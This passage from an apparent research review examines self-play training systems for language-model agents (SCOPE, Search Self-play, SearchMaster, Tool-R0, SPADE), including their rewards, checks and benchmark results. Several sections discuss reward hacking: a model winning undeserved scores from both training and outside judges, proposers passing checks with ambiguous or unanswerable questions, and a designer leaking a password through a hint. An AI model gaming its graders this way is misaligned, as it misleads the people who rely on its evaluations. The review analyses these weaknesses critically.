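The judge may also favor the solver because both began as the same model. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, measured this bias with criteria that a program can check. On coding tasks, Qwen3-4B was 2.2 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failures as those of unrelated models, and GPT-5 was 20 times as likely. On medical criteria the bias was smaller, and some judges graded their own answers more strictly. *The Judge Is Not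 Impartial* (2026) found that hiding the name of each answer's author removed only about 8% of the bias in medical comparisons.

If the judge in SCOPE were equally lenient toward all of the solver's answers, it would do little direct harm, because GRPO compares those answers only with one another. A judge that preferred answers resembling its own writing would be a bigger problem, because it would reward the solver for not changing how it writes.

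GPT-5.4-mini, which had no part in the training, graded SCOPE's open-ended benchmarks, so the gains don't come only from exploiting the frozen judge's weaknesses. But an outside judge can have the same weaknesses. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which a model learned to get undeservedly high scores from both its training judge and the separate judge meant to measure its real quality, and won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing benchmark. SCOPE's creative-writing gains of 3.5 to 5.4 points are therefore less certain than its gains on short factual questions, where the grader had a known answer to compare with.

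## Questions built and checked with a search engine (Search Self-play)

In SPICE and SCOPE, a model decides what a correct answer contains. *Search Self-play* (Lu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) instead gives the proposer the answer and has it find a question. One model plays both proposer and solver, and it can use a search engine in either role. The proposer can't get the gold answer wrong, because it doesn't write it, but it can write a question that leads to a different answer or to several.

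### From an answer to a question

In one of the paper's examples, the proposer receives the answer "Castle Drogo" and an instruction to write a question that takes three searches. It looks up the castle's architect, Edwin Lutyens, then his work with the garden designer Gertrude Jekyll, then the garden they made at Hestercombe House. The resulting question is which 20th-century castle in Devon was designed by the architect who created that garden with Jekyll. The solver, which sees only the question, searches for Jekyll's partner at Hestercombe, finds Lutyens, searches for a castle he designed in Devon and answers correctly.

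The search engine returns three passages at a time from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, and each attempt can include up to ten searches.

The 50,000 starting answers come from existing training sets, including Natural Questions and HotpotQA, two large collections of questions with known answers. About a quarter are names of people, and others are dates, places or pieces of music. People had already decided that these answers were worth asking about, although Lu and colleagues describe the method as working "without any supervision". Natural Questions and HotpotQA also provide two of the paper's seven benchmarks, but with different questions.

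This overlap probably helps little. In *Knowledge-Graph Paths as Intermediate Supervision for Self-Evolving Search Agents*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the method with answers taken from Wikidata, an open database of facts, and the average score fell by only 0.8 points for one model and 0.7 for another.

### The retrieval check

Simple filters first reject a proposal if the question is missing, badly formatted or very short, if the question contains the answer, or if the proposer never searched.

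The retrieval check then gathers every page the proposer found and adds four unrelated pages from other questions in the same batch. A model has to answer the question from these pages alone. The question enters training only if its answer matches the given answer.

The paper describes the solver as doing this check, but the experiments use Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct by default. Most of the models being trained have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a larger outside model filters the questions they learn from.

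The solver makes five attempts at each accepted question, this time with the search engine, and a language model judges whether its answers match the given one. The proposer's reward is 1 minus the pass rate. Lu and colleagues express the whole game as a constrained objective, which in simplified notation is

min_u max_v E[R(ρ)], subject to E[R(σ)] = 1

Here u is the proposer's way of writing questions and v is the solver's way of answering them. ρ is an attempt with the search engine, and σ is an attempt with only the proposer's pages. R is 1 if the attempt is correct and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over answers, questions and attempts. The proposer tries to write questions that the solver gets wrong, while the solver tries to get them right. Each question must be answerable from the proposer's pages.

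Training the proposer directly to meet the constraint proved inefficient, so Lu and colleagues discard the questions that fail it. The constraint requires the checker to answer correctly every time, but the checker tries each question only once, so this filter is an approximation. A question that the checker would answer correctly half the time has an even chance of being kept.

Such leaks matter because, unlike in the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the proposer earns the maximum reward of 1 when the solver never answers its question correctly. An unanswerable question that gets past the check can therefore earn the maximum reward.

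Luo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Heterogeneous Co-Evolution Learning for Tool-Efficient Search Agents with Zero Labels*, tested the same reward in their own search system. The solver failed all five attempts on 84% of the valid questions, compared with 44% when the reward was highest at a pass rate of one half. The solver's final accuracy was also lower, 36.0 against 37.6. They point out that complete failure may indicate a wrong answer, an ambiguous question or missing evidence. Their validity check doesn't test whether the evidence supports the answer, so the problem may be smaller in Search Self-play. There, the solver's success rate on the proposer's questions rose early in training and later declined only slightly.

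### Questions that pass the check without having one answer

Lu and colleagues describe how a proposer could exploit a check that used only the pages it had retrieved. For example, it could retrieve five biographies and generate the question "Who is the earliest-born individual?" The checker would find the right person by comparing five birth dates. The solver would have to search all of Wikipedia without a list of candidates, so it would almost certainly fail, and the proposer would earn close to the full reward.

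The unrelated pages make this strategy riskier because the proposer can't predict which ones will be added. If one of them describes somebody born earlier, the checker will give that person as the answer and the question will fail. A question with enough detail to identify one person should still pass.

This protection is only partial. If all four extra pages are biographies and the birth dates are in random order, the earliest-born of the nine people will be one of the additions 44% of the time. The bad question therefore still passes more than half the time, and more often if some of the extra pages are about rivers or films.

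An example from the paper's appendix is harder to catch. Given the answer "Otis Williams", the proposer searched for his name, learned that he belonged to the vocal group the Temptations, and submitted the question "Temptations singer". The group has had many singers. A checker with a page about Williams can easily guess which one the question means, but the solver can't. One of its attempts gave David Ruffin and another gave Otis Williams. Both men sang with the group, but only the second answer earned a reward. Because the rewards are mixed, the question provides a training signal for GRPO, which trains the model to prefer one correct answer over another. Unrelated pages offer little help here because they are unlikely to mention another member of the group.

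The check therefore shows that the proposer's pages are enough to reach the given answer, but not that it is the only correct answer. The proposer's instructions forbid questions that a model could answer from memory, but no filter removes them.

### Results on nine models

Three of the seven benchmarks contain general questions, which usually depend on one fact, and the other four contain multi-hop questions, which require linking several facts. Lu and colleagues used 500 questions from each benchmark except Bamboogle, which has only 125. The table shows average scores before and after training, alongside those from Wu and colleagues' rerun. Other groups had already trained ZeroSearch, Search-R1 and R-Search to use a search engine.

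| Starting model | Lu and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 22.3 → 48.7 | 21.7 → 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 41.5 → 49.5 | 39.4 → 47.1 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 36.7 → 46.3 | 35.6 → 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 52.5 → 56.3 | 50.9 → 54.9 |
| ZeroSearch-7B | 43.6 → 45.9 | 42.7 → 45.2 |
| Search-R1-7B | 53.9 → 55.7 | 52.5 → 54.4 |
| R-Search-7B | 52.8 → 54.6 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 54.8 → 56.9 | 52.3 → 54.2 |
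| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 55.1 → 58.5 | 52.4 → 55.2 |

Much of the base model's 26.4-point gain probably comes from learning to call the search tool and answer in the required format, since its instruction-tuned version started 19 points higher and finished at nearly the same level.

The three models that could already search gained only about 2 points each. The standard error of an average over this many questions is about 1 point, so a single gain of that size would be weak evidence. But all nine models improved, and Wu and colleagues found similar gains in the eight they retested. They also graded the answers with a different model, DeepSeek-V3.2. This makes the results more convincing, because Lu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct both to screen the training questions and to grade the benchmarks.

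Wu and colleagues also found that a 3-billion-parameter model didn't improve, scoring 35.1 before training and 34.7 after. The gain for the 14-billion-parameter model depended on a judge that accepts different wordings. When they required an exact match instead, its score fell from 41.5 to 38.9.

### Almost all of the gain depends on the check

Lu and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct without the retrieval check and with different numbers of unrelated pages. The first row of the table gives the untrained model's averages, calculated from its individual benchmark scores.

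| Version | General questions | Multi-hop questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 48.2 | 36.5 |
| No retrieval check | 49.5 | 36.7 |
| Check without extra pages | 58.5 | 38.2 |
| Check with one extra page | 58.5 | 36.9 |
| Check with four extra pages | 60.0 | 41.6 |
| Check with seven extra pages | 57.8 | 35.9 |

Without the check, training hardly improved the model, even though every gold answer came from an existing dataset. Adding the check raised the general score by 9 points. Pu and colleagues also found, using programs, that a correct answer key didn't make up for bad tasks.

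The evidence for the unrelated pages is weaker. Adding four pages improved the multi-hop score by 3.4 points, but adding one lowered it by 1.3 and adding seven lowered it by 2.3. Lu and colleagues suggest that seven pages confuse the checker, but the pattern could be partly random, since the multi-hop averages have a standard error of about 1.5 points. They also chose four pages using the same benchmarks as the main results, so those results may be slightly too favorable.

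### The proposer has to learn to write usable questions

Almost none of the proposer's questions pass the check at the start of training, but about half do by the end. In Wu and colleagues' rerun, 8.3% passed early on, which they attribute to the proposer being given an isolated answer without context. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the answer is "George Smith", and the first search returns a politician, a historian and an artist with that name.

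Wu and colleagues gave the proposer a chain of linked Wikidata facts ending in the answer. More of its early questions passed the check, but Qwen3-8B's average benchmark score rose only from 54.9 to 55.2. Giving the solver partial credit when it failed but mentioned names from the chain added another 0.9 points.

Because so few questions pass, Lu and colleagues fill out each training batch with valid questions from earlier steps and empty this store every ten steps. With Qwen2.5-7B-Base, this gave the average of 48.7 shown above, compared with 44.4 when the store was never emptied and 42.4 when new questions were generated until the batch was full. Some reuse therefore helped the solver, as long as questions didn't stay in use for too long.

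The low pass rate also makes the proposer's training sensitive to how rejected questions are scored. A rejected question normally earns 0. When Lu and colleagues changed this to −0.1, the proposer's output became increasingly random and the share of valid questions fell toward zero. The solver's training reward kept rising, but only because it was repeating old questions. The Absolute Zero Reasoner subtracts a full point for an invalid proposal without collapsing. Search Self-play probably differs because nearly every early proposal fails, so the penalty discourages whatever the model writes and gives it no information about what would work.

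Lu and colleagues trained each role alone, again starting from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, to test whether both need to learn. The general and multi-hop averages below are calculated from the individual benchmark scores.

| Training | General questions | Multi-hop questions | Overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 48.2 | 36.5 | 41.5 |
| Solver only | 53.3 | 37.4 | 44.2 |
| Proposer only | 57.3 | 30.0 | 41.7 |
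| Both roles | 60.0 | 41.6 | 49.5 |

When only the solver was trained, it soon succeeded on about 90% of the fixed proposer's questions, and its scores on two of the benchmarks rose and then fell. Training only the proposer helped more with general questions, even though the model never practiced answering them with the search engine. Both roles share the same weights, and Lu and colleagues suggest the proposer picked up general search skills. But the model's multi-hop score dropped by 6.5 points.

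Training the proposer thus matters here, as it did in SPICE and SCOPE. Luo and colleagues saw a similar effect in their search system, where freezing the proposer lowered the average score from 38.2 to 33.7.

### SearchMaster: from a document to a chain of evidence

A fixed list of answers limits what the proposer can ask about. *Dr. Zero* (2026) is a search agent that trains without such a list, and its proposer finds its own material by searching. *SearchMaster* (Tan, Cao and colleagues, 2026) also does without preset answers, but concentrates on the problem of questions that mention several documents and need only one of them. The Castle Drogo question may be an example, because the castle was the last to be built in England, so "20th-century castle in Devon" probably identifies it without Lutyens, Jekyll or the garden.

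SearchMaster starts from a random document in a local collection of about 15 million. The model can search the collection, open a document, or find an exact phrase in one it has opened. The proposer picks a person, place or fact from the starting document, searches for a connected document, takes a new fact from it and continues. It records these steps as an evidence chain, then writes a question that should require the whole chain, along with the answer.

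Four filters follow. They remove tasks for which the proposer did too little searching or opening, and tasks with missing parts or fewer than two pieces of evidence. A verifier then judges whether the question is valid, the retrieved material supports the answer and the chain makes sense. Finally, the verifier tries to answer the question without tools, and a correct answer disqualifies the question. Search Self-play has no equivalent of this last filter.

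The verifier also marks the solver's answers. Like SCOPE's judge, it is a frozen copy of the starting model, so it may share the solver's mistakes. *False Frontiers* (2026) points out that retrieval gives a model better access to evidence, but a label still depends on the trained model that evaluates it.

### Measuring difficulty by search depth

The proposer writes eight tasks for each starting document, and the solver makes eight attempts at every task that passes the filters. A task earns a low reward of 0.2 if all the attempts succeed or all fail. For mixed results, the reward depends on how much the solver had to search:

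reward = 0.2 + 0.8 × min(h/10, 1)

where h is the smallest number of different search queries in any successful attempt. Suppose three attempts succeed, using 4, 7 and 12 queries. Then h is 4 and the reward is 0.52. If another attempt succeeds with a single query, the reward drops to 0.28, because that attempt has found a shortcut. Tan and colleagues use the minimum instead of the average for this reason.

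The pass rate no longer affects the reward directly. A task with one success can receive the same reward as a task with seven, although a task with more successes has more chances to reveal a shortcut. The formula also measures how much the solver searched, so an inefficient solver can make an easy question seem to require a deep search.

The minimum number of searches settled at 2 to 3 with a reward based on the pass rate, but stayed between 8 and 10 with the new reward. This confirms that the new reward changes the quantity it measures, but it isn't independent evidence that the questions are better.

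### A penalty for opening too many pages

As training continued, both roles opened more and more documents per search. Tan and colleagues examined attempts from late in training in which the solver opened documents at least twice as often as it searched, and found that 56.3% of the extra openings were of documents it had already seen.

They therefore subtract a penalty based on the ratio of openings to searches. The penalty is zero up to a ratio of 1.5, then rises steadily to a maximum of 0.5 at a ratio of 2.5. A solver that opens 20 documents during 10 searches has a ratio of 2, so a correct answer earns 0.75 instead of 1. The solver can still open many documents if it also searches often. The same penalty applies to the proposer on tasks that earn the search-depth reward.

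### Gains on harder search benchmarks

Tan and colleagues trained two Qwen3.5 models for 20 iterations, with 64 starting documents per iteration. They tested the models on BrowseComp-Plus, whose fixed document collection comes from a different source than the training collection, and on five benchmarks that use the live web. GPT-5 graded the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

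| Benchmark | 9-billion-parameter model | 27-billion-parameter model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 30.1 → 60.2 | 54.5 → 72.3 |
| BrowseComp | 20.9 → 28.8 | 26.5 → 41.9 |
| GAIA | 50.5 → 57.3 | 58.3 → 75.7 |
| SEAL-0 | 26.1 → 35.1 | 30.6 → 38.3 |
| WebWalkerQA | 41.5 → 59.7 | 63.7 → 66.9 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 60.0 → 68.0 | 74.0 → 80.0 |
| Average | 38.2 → 51.5 | 51.3 → 62.5 |

Trained with only 1,280 starting documents and no human-written questions, the smaller model doubled its score on BrowseComp-Plus, from 250 to 500 correct answers out of 830. On the live web, both models gained about 10 points on average, so the skills carry over, but the largest gains came with a fixed collection like the one used in training. Three of the live benchmarks have only 100 to 111 questions, so their individual results are less certain.

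The next table shows how the parts of the system affect the smaller model's score on BrowseComp-Plus. Plain self-play keeps the filters and the verifier, but rewards the proposer most when half of the attempts succeed.

| Version | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 30.1 |
| Plain self-play | 45.2 |
| With evidence chains | 53.3 |
| With the search-depth reward | 52.9 |
| With both | 57.7 |
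| With both and the opening penalty | 60.2 |

Plain self-play produced half of the total gain. Evidence chains and the search-depth reward each added about 8 points alone, and together they added 12.5. The opening penalty added another 2.5, not much more than the standard error of about 1.7. Every version kept the filters, so the experiment doesn't measure how much of the gain depends on them.

Tan and colleagues also had another language model, GLM-5, classify 10,000 tasks from each of three proposers. With ordinary instructions, 24.2% of the untrained model's tasks needed several documents. Instructions to build an evidence chain raised this to 45.6%, and training raised it to 78.6%. The share of invalid tasks, which either gave away the answer or lacked support in the evidence, fell from 28.7% to 15.8% and then 6.4%. These categories don't identify questions with several correct answers,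 such as "Temptations singer".

Results from Luo and colleagues also suggest that a chain makes multi-hop questions more likely but doesn't guarantee them. Their program builds the chain by looking for names that occur in the same sentence. The share of valid questions that needed only one step was 95.2% without a chain, 71.7% with one, and still 54.7% after training.

SearchMaster and Search Self-play have not been compared directly, and their published scores come from different models and benchmarks. Luo and colleagues explain that search systems of this kind are hard to compare fairly because their task sources, checks and search limits all differ. Training SearchMaster also takes a lot of computation, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge. One starting document can require 64 solver attempts, each with up to 200 tool calls, and the model learns from at most eight of those attempts. Tan and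 colleagues also note that a local collection may not capture the variety of the live web or how quickly it changes.

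## Tool-calling tasks generated from tool definitions (Tool-R0)

Unlike a search engine, which takes only a line of text, some tools have several fields that must be filled in correctly. A language model can usually recover from a bad search query by searching again, but if it fills in a field incorrectly, it can book the wrong flight or delete the wrong record. The model learns how to use such a tool from its definition, which consists of a name, a plain-language description and a list of arguments. The definition gives each argument's type, such as text or a whole number, and specifies which arguments are required. For example, a flight-booking tool could require two cities and a date as text, and the number of passengers as a whole number.

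A tool-calling task gives the model a user's request and a list of tool definitions. The model has to choose a tool and fill in its arguments, and the gold answer is the call or calls that would satisfy the request. *Tool-R0* (Acikgoz, Qian and colleagues, 2026) trained small models entirely on such tasks, which the models had written themselves.

### The proposer invents the tools too

Tool-R0's only outside input is a short specification, which a program draws at random for each task. The specification names one of 32 domains, such as finance, travel or vehicle control. It also sets the number of available tools (two to eight), the number of tool calls in the reference answer, and whether the request is a single message or a short conversation. About 18% of tasks need two calls, and none needs more.

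The proposer (the "generator" in the paper) writes everything else: the request, the definition of every tool the solver can choose from and the gold calls. The tools have no code to run, so the solver only writes calls as text, and a program compares them with the gold calls. Acikgoz and colleagues nevertheless describe the solver as learning through "real-world tool calls".

Tool-R0's tool definitions ground its tasks much more weakly than a document or a repository would, because the same model writes both the definition and the gold call. A program can check that the call fits the definition, but the definition adds no facts or software that the model didn't already know about. The advantage is that anyone can switch the system to a new domain by changing a line in the specification.

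### Rewards for the proposer

The proposer and solver start as copies of the same model and train separately with GRPO. In each of three iterations, the proposer trains for 50 steps against a frozen solver. Its reward has four parts:

- **Format:** the output contains the required sections, and a program can read the menu and the gold calls.
- **Validity:** the proposer earns 0.4 if the gold call names a tool on the menu, 0.4 if it includes every required argument, and 0.2 if the argument values appear word for word in the request.
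- **Difficulty:** the reward is highest when the solver matches the gold call in two to six of eight attempts. It falls gradually outside that range and is zero if no attempt matches.
- **Coherence:** the frozen solver rates the task from 1 to 5, based on whether the request is realistic and the gold call satisfies it.

To save computation, Tool-R0's validity check doesn't test types strictly, so a call can pass with text where the definition asks for a number. The stricter checker in *Gecko* (2026), a simulator for tool calls, rejects wrong types, arguments that aren't in the definition, and values outside a permitted range or list. But its fixed rules still can't determine whether a permitted value is the one the user wanted. For that, Tool-R0 relies mainly on the coherence rating, which comes from a model with at most 3 billion parameters.

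### Filtering and ordering the tasks

After each round of proposer training, the frozen proposer writes 10,000 tasks. A program removes near-duplicates by comparing simplified versions of the requests, tools and calls. For cross-verification, the solver then attempts each task several times, and Tool-R0 discards tasks where the solver's calls rarely agree with the gold calls. Tool-R0 sorts the rest by pass rate, selects 2,000 with a mix of domains and difficulty levels, and trains the solver on the easier ones first.

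Cross-verification can catch a careless error in a gold call, but not a mistake that both roles make. It can also discard good tasks, because low agreement may mean that the task is hard, not that the gold call is wrong.

The solver gets partial credit for each gold call, with 0.2 for the right tool, up to 0.3 for the right argument names and up to 0.5 for the right values. One extra call reduces the total by a fifth.

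### A valid booking on the wrong date

A call can be well-formed but incorrect, as an example in the paper unintentionally shows. In the third iteration, the proposer wrote a request for a round trip from New York to Paris in the first week of July 2023, including a hotel. The gold calls instead set the flight's departure for June 1 and the hotel check-in for June 2.

Both tools are available, every required argument is present and every value has the right type, so the calls would pass a schema check against the tool definitions. But the user would have a booking for the wrong month. The Tool-R0 paper presents this task as a sign of better planning and doesn't mention the error.

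The word-for-word test penalizes the right date and the wrong one equally. The request doesn't contain "2023-06-01", so the gold call loses 0.2, but it would lose the same amount with "2023-07-01". The proposer can avoid the penalty by writing requests that already give dates in the tool's format. Solvers would then get less practice converting dates, which real users often leave to the agent.

If the solver trained on this task, it would learn the wrong month. A rollout that matches the gold calls except that it uses July dates gets an accuracy score of about 0.82, while one that uses the June dates gets 1. This small gap has a large effect because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. If two of four rollouts choose each month, the June rollouts have an advantage of +0.87 and the July ones −0.87, the same as if the July rollouts had scored 0. Cross-verification should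 remove the task if the solver usually chooses July, but not if it usually makes the proposer's mistake.

Wrong values are also the main problem when the definitions come from real software. Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna (2026), in *Agent Seer*, had a model write 337 test scenarios from seven published sets of definitions, including those for Git and Slack, without running any tools. Only 3 of 893 calls named a tool that didn't exist. But a judge model found the arguments fully correct in only 42% of the records it graded, with wrong values by far the most common fault. A judge from a different model family also found wrong values more often than any other fault.

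Real definitions are harder to use than the ones in Tool-R0's examples. The Git tools in that study averaged 11 arguments, nearly all optional, and one argument name meant different things in different tools. Tool-R0 forbids arguments that contain lists or nested data, so its solver isn't trained on those either.

A real definition can also conflict with the answer key. *SPRING-5* (2026), a study of tool documentation, examined 121 test queries that neither of two models answered correctly. In four, the answer key required a value the definition didn't allow, and seven needed an argument the definition left out. In four others, the models miscalculated a date stated in the request.

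### Gains on five benchmarks

Acikgoz and colleagues tested four models on ToolAlpaca, Seal-Tools, NexusRaven, API-Bank and SNIPS. These benchmarks cover choosing a tool, combining several calls, following a conversation and identifying what a user wants. As in training, a program compares the model's calls with the expected ones without running them. The paper's reported averages differ by up to 2.1 points from those calculated from its individual scores, so the averages below are recalculated.

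| Starting model | Before training | After Tool-R0 | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct | 15.5 | 31.1 | 15.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct | 24.9 | 47.3 | 22.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 43.8 | 48.6 | 4.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 37.9 | 42.5 | 4.6 |

The two smallest models improved greatly, while the 3-billion-parameter models gained less than 5 points. Before training, most failures were structural, such as choosing the wrong tool or adding an argument that didn't belong. Training with Tool-R0 cut these by nearly half. Wrong values and missing arguments also became less common, but they remained the main obstacle. This fits Tool-R0's design, which uses a program to check structure but relies mostly on the model to judge whether the values are right.

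The researchers also trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on four existing datasets of 4,000 to 210,000 examples. The average scores ranged from 43.6 to 46.1, below Tool-R0's 47.3. But this lead depends on Seal-Tools, where Tool-R0 scored 83.0 and the next-best model 72.8. On each of the other four benchmarks, at least one existing dataset produced a better score. Without Seal-Tools, Tool-R0 averages 38.4, behind ToolRL at 39.4 and ToolACE at 39.1.

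The comparison is also less clear-cut than the paper's contrast between self-play and human expertise suggests. Several cooperating models generated ToolACE's conversations, according to *SFT or RL for Tool-Calling Agents?* (2026). Three of the four comparison models also learned by imitating examples, while Tool-R0 and ToolRL used reinforcement learning. In the 2026 paper's controlled experiments, imitation worked better on tests from the training dataset, but GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, had a modest advantage on other datasets, which could explain part of Tool-R0's lead. Even so, roughly matching models trained on these datasets without using any of their examples is a strong result for such a small model.

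Self-play can also prepare a model for training on existing data. Training a model to imitate ToolACE's examples after self-play raised its average score to 48.1, compared with 44.7 for training on ToolACE alone.

### Separate weights matter most

The next table shows the effect of changing one part of the system at a time. It uses the paper's own averages for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, because the paper doesn't give individual scores for these versions.

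| Version | Average |
| --- | --- |
| Before training | 24.9 |
| Full system | 47.8 |
| Proposer and solver share weights | 30.4 |
| Proposer frozen from the start | 41.7 |
| No difficulty reward | 43.5 |
| Difficulty reward with sharp cutoffs | 44.1 |

Sharing weights between the two roles eliminated about three-quarters of the gain. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that training the two roles changes the weights in conflicting ways, and conclude that separate weights are essential. That may be true of this system, but the Absolute Zero Reasoner, SPICE and Search Self-play all improved with shared weights.

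Training the proposer added 6.2 points, so it mattered more here than in the Absolute Zero Reasoner. The difficulty reward added 4.3 points, but nearly all of that gain disappeared when the reward dropped to zero immediately outside the target range. One reason may be that eight attempts give only a rough estimate of difficulty. A task that the solver passes 75% of the time is just inside the range, but the solver will pass it seven or eight times out of eight about 37% of the time. With sharp cutoffs, the task would then earn no difficulty reward.

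Tool-R0 doesn't test the system without cross-verification, so how much that step contributes is unknown. It reports that removing the specification led to repetitive, narrow tasks, but gives no scores for this. It also lacks a full analysis of variation between runs, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

Tool-R0 extended training to five iterations, but most of the improvement came early. The smaller models peaked around the third iteration and then leveled off or declined slightly, while Qwen2.5-3B kept improving slowly. Tool-R0 suggests that the two roles may reach the limit of what the starting model knows, and proposes adding a stronger model or working tools as an outside source.

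### What running the tools would add

If the booking tool ran, even on a mock database, a program could inspect the resulting record and accept any sequence of calls that produced the right booking, instead of requiring a match with one gold call. Tests of AI agents often check the final state in this way, as *VeriEvolve* (2026) explains, and *SPADE* (2026) brings such checks into self-play with simulated tools. Running the tools would also let the solver practice using one tool's output as another's input, which Tool-R0 discourages by favoring tasks that state every value in the request. This is a serious gap because in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking* (2025), which did run the calls, more than 66% of every tested model's failures came from trying to use a value it hadn't yet obtained. But execution alone wouldn't catch the wrong month, because the program would still need to be given July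 as the correct one. A tool's report of success isn't enough either. *SilentProbe* (2026) describes a commercial people-search service that ignored a badly formatted limit on company size, reported success and returned 160,884 records, mostly from companies outside the requested range.

Real tools can also supply the gold answers. In *Firefly* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 called real tools first and then wrote questions about what they returned, such as which of two web domains was registered first. Claude is much stronger than the model being trained, so this isn't self-play. A judge model rejected nearly half of the candidates, leaving 5,144 tasks at a total cost of about $47,000. Training on them raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on held-out tasks from 28.1% to 41.5%, and the model also improved on benchmarks with other tools. To make the results repeatable,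 the researchers kept only tools that need no login and store nothing between calls, which rules out tools for making bookings.

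## Environments the model writes as code (SPADE)

In *SPADE*, the proposer also writes the working code that Tool-R0's tools lack. Each task is a complete Python program, called an environment, that sets up a situation, responds to the solver's actions and calculates the reward. One model acts as both the proposer (the paper's "Environment Designer") and the solver (its "Reasoning Agent"). This proposer has more freedom than those in the earlier systems, because any game or simulated service that fits in a program can become a task, but the model also writes the rules for its own rewards.

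### A game in two functions

SPADE uses a standard interface from reinforcement learning. The `reset()` function starts a new game and returns the opening text. The `step()` function takes one action from the player, updates the game, and returns new text, a reward and a signal indicating whether the game is over.

The paper illustrates this with a word-guessing game. `reset()` secretly picks "spade", "trace", "lemon" or "graph" and gives the player six tries. Suppose the word is "trace" and the player guesses "spade". `step()` returns `--G-G`, where the Gs mark the A and the E as correct letters in the correct place. A Y would mark a letter that belongs elsewhere in the word. The reward is 0 and five tries remain. If the player then guesses "trace", `step()` returns a reward of 1 and ends the game. The game also ends, with no reward, after six wrong guesses.

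A mathematics question fits the same interface as a game with one step. Because the program keeps track of what has happened, it can also run long tasks in which early actions affect later ones.

### Writing a game and a hint

For each game, the proposer receives a document and one of six skills, such as logical deduction or spatial reasoning. Its instructions require hidden information, a goal that takes several actions, and partial rewards for progress, and they rule out quizzes that the player could finish with a single answer. The programs average about 320 lines.

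SPADE discards programs that crash. For each one that runs, the model reads the code and writes a hint of a few sentences, which can explain the key idea but must not give the exact answer. In the word game, a hint could be that most of the possible words contain an A.

The solver never sees the code. It plays each game 16 times with the hint and 64 times without it, and trains only on the plays without it. SPADE uses 24 games at a time and replaces them every four training steps, for 400 steps in all.

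### Hint-based regret

The hint lets SPADE estimate whether the solver could learn to do better at a game. It calculates

regret = average reward with the hint − average reward without it

Suppose the solver wins a game 50% of the time on its own and 80% of the time with the hint. The regret is the difference, 0.30, which suggests that the game is learnable, since the solver can already do better once it has the right idea. If it wins 95% of the time alone and 97% with the hint, it has mastered the game and the regret is 0.02. If it never wins either way, the game is intractable and the regret is 0. Writing impossible games therefore doesn't help a proposer maximize regret.

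The idea comes from PAIRED, which *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced for simpler settings. PAIRED trains two solvers and rewards the designer for the gap between one solver's best result and the other's average. SPADE avoids training a second solver by giving the first one a hint.

A designer can also widen the gap in unhelpful ways. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a PAIRED designer that appeared to tell the two solvers apart, making the task easier for one and harder for the other. In SPADE, the proposer could write a game that requires a password found only in the code, then put the password in the hint. The regret would be 1, the highest possible, but the solver couldn't learn the password through practice.

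The instructions forbid such a hint, but the paper describes no check that enforces this. In one of its examples, the hint nearly gives away the measurements the player needs to make and raises the average score from 0 to 1.

Games like the password game could also stall training. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) showed in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* that a designer that maximizes regret can keep returning to tasks where regret can't fall any further, while the solver stops learning from other tasks that would still help. *SPADE* proves that, in an idealized version of the method, the solver ends up playing every game as well as it can. But the password game violates two of the proof's assumptions: that whatever the solver can do with a hint, it can learn to do without one, and that hints aren't chosen strategically.

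### The reward SPADE actually uses

In practice, regret determines less than half of the proposer's reward:

reward = 0.4 × R + 0.6 × D

R is the regret divided by 0.15, limited to between 0 and 1. D is 1 when the solver's win rate without the hint is between 0.4 and 0.6, and falls steadily to 0 at rates of 0.15 and 0.85. The table applies the formula to six invented games.

| Game | Win rate alone | Win rate with hint | Regret | Proposer's reward |
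| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Learnable, medium difficulty | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Medium difficulty, useless hint | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Learnable but hard | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Password in the hint | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| Mastered | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Intractable | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The difficulty term makes the password game less rewarding for the proposer than an ordinary game of medium difficulty. It also compensates for noise in the regret, which is estimated from only 16 plays with the hint and 16 without. If the solver wins a game half the time regardless of the hint, the measured regret will exceed 0.15 by chance about 19% of the time, and the proposer will then earn the full reward for a useless hint.

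For the two smaller models, measured regret was negative for long stretches, perhaps because the hints misled the solver. The difficulty term must have provided most of the training signal in those periods, yet both models improved.

The researchers compared this standard reward with one based on how far the solver's score on a game differs from its recent average for the same skill. The alternative can reward a game the solver can't win as highly as one it has mastered, but it raised the largest model's average benchmark score from 50.2 to 55.9, compared with 58.3 for the standard reward. They didn't test the difficulty term alone, so it is unclear how much the hints contribute.

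### Where the grounding comes from

SPADE checks that each program works by starting the environment, calling `reset()` and trying a few actions. About 85% of the programs from the largest model ran as written. Most of the others had simple formatting mistakes that the training software could repair. The proposer gets up to five attempts at each environment.

The corpus supplies subject matter. Games draw on 10,000 mathematics and 5,000 science documents, including web pages, forum posts and textbooks, and tool-use environments draw on 15,000 documents about code. The proposer turned a physics problem about a heated gas into a simulated laboratory, and a post about a car loan co-signed by the writer's grandfather into a game about keeping the car. It uses the document as a starting point and invents the rules itself, whereas in SPICE the document provides the gold answer.

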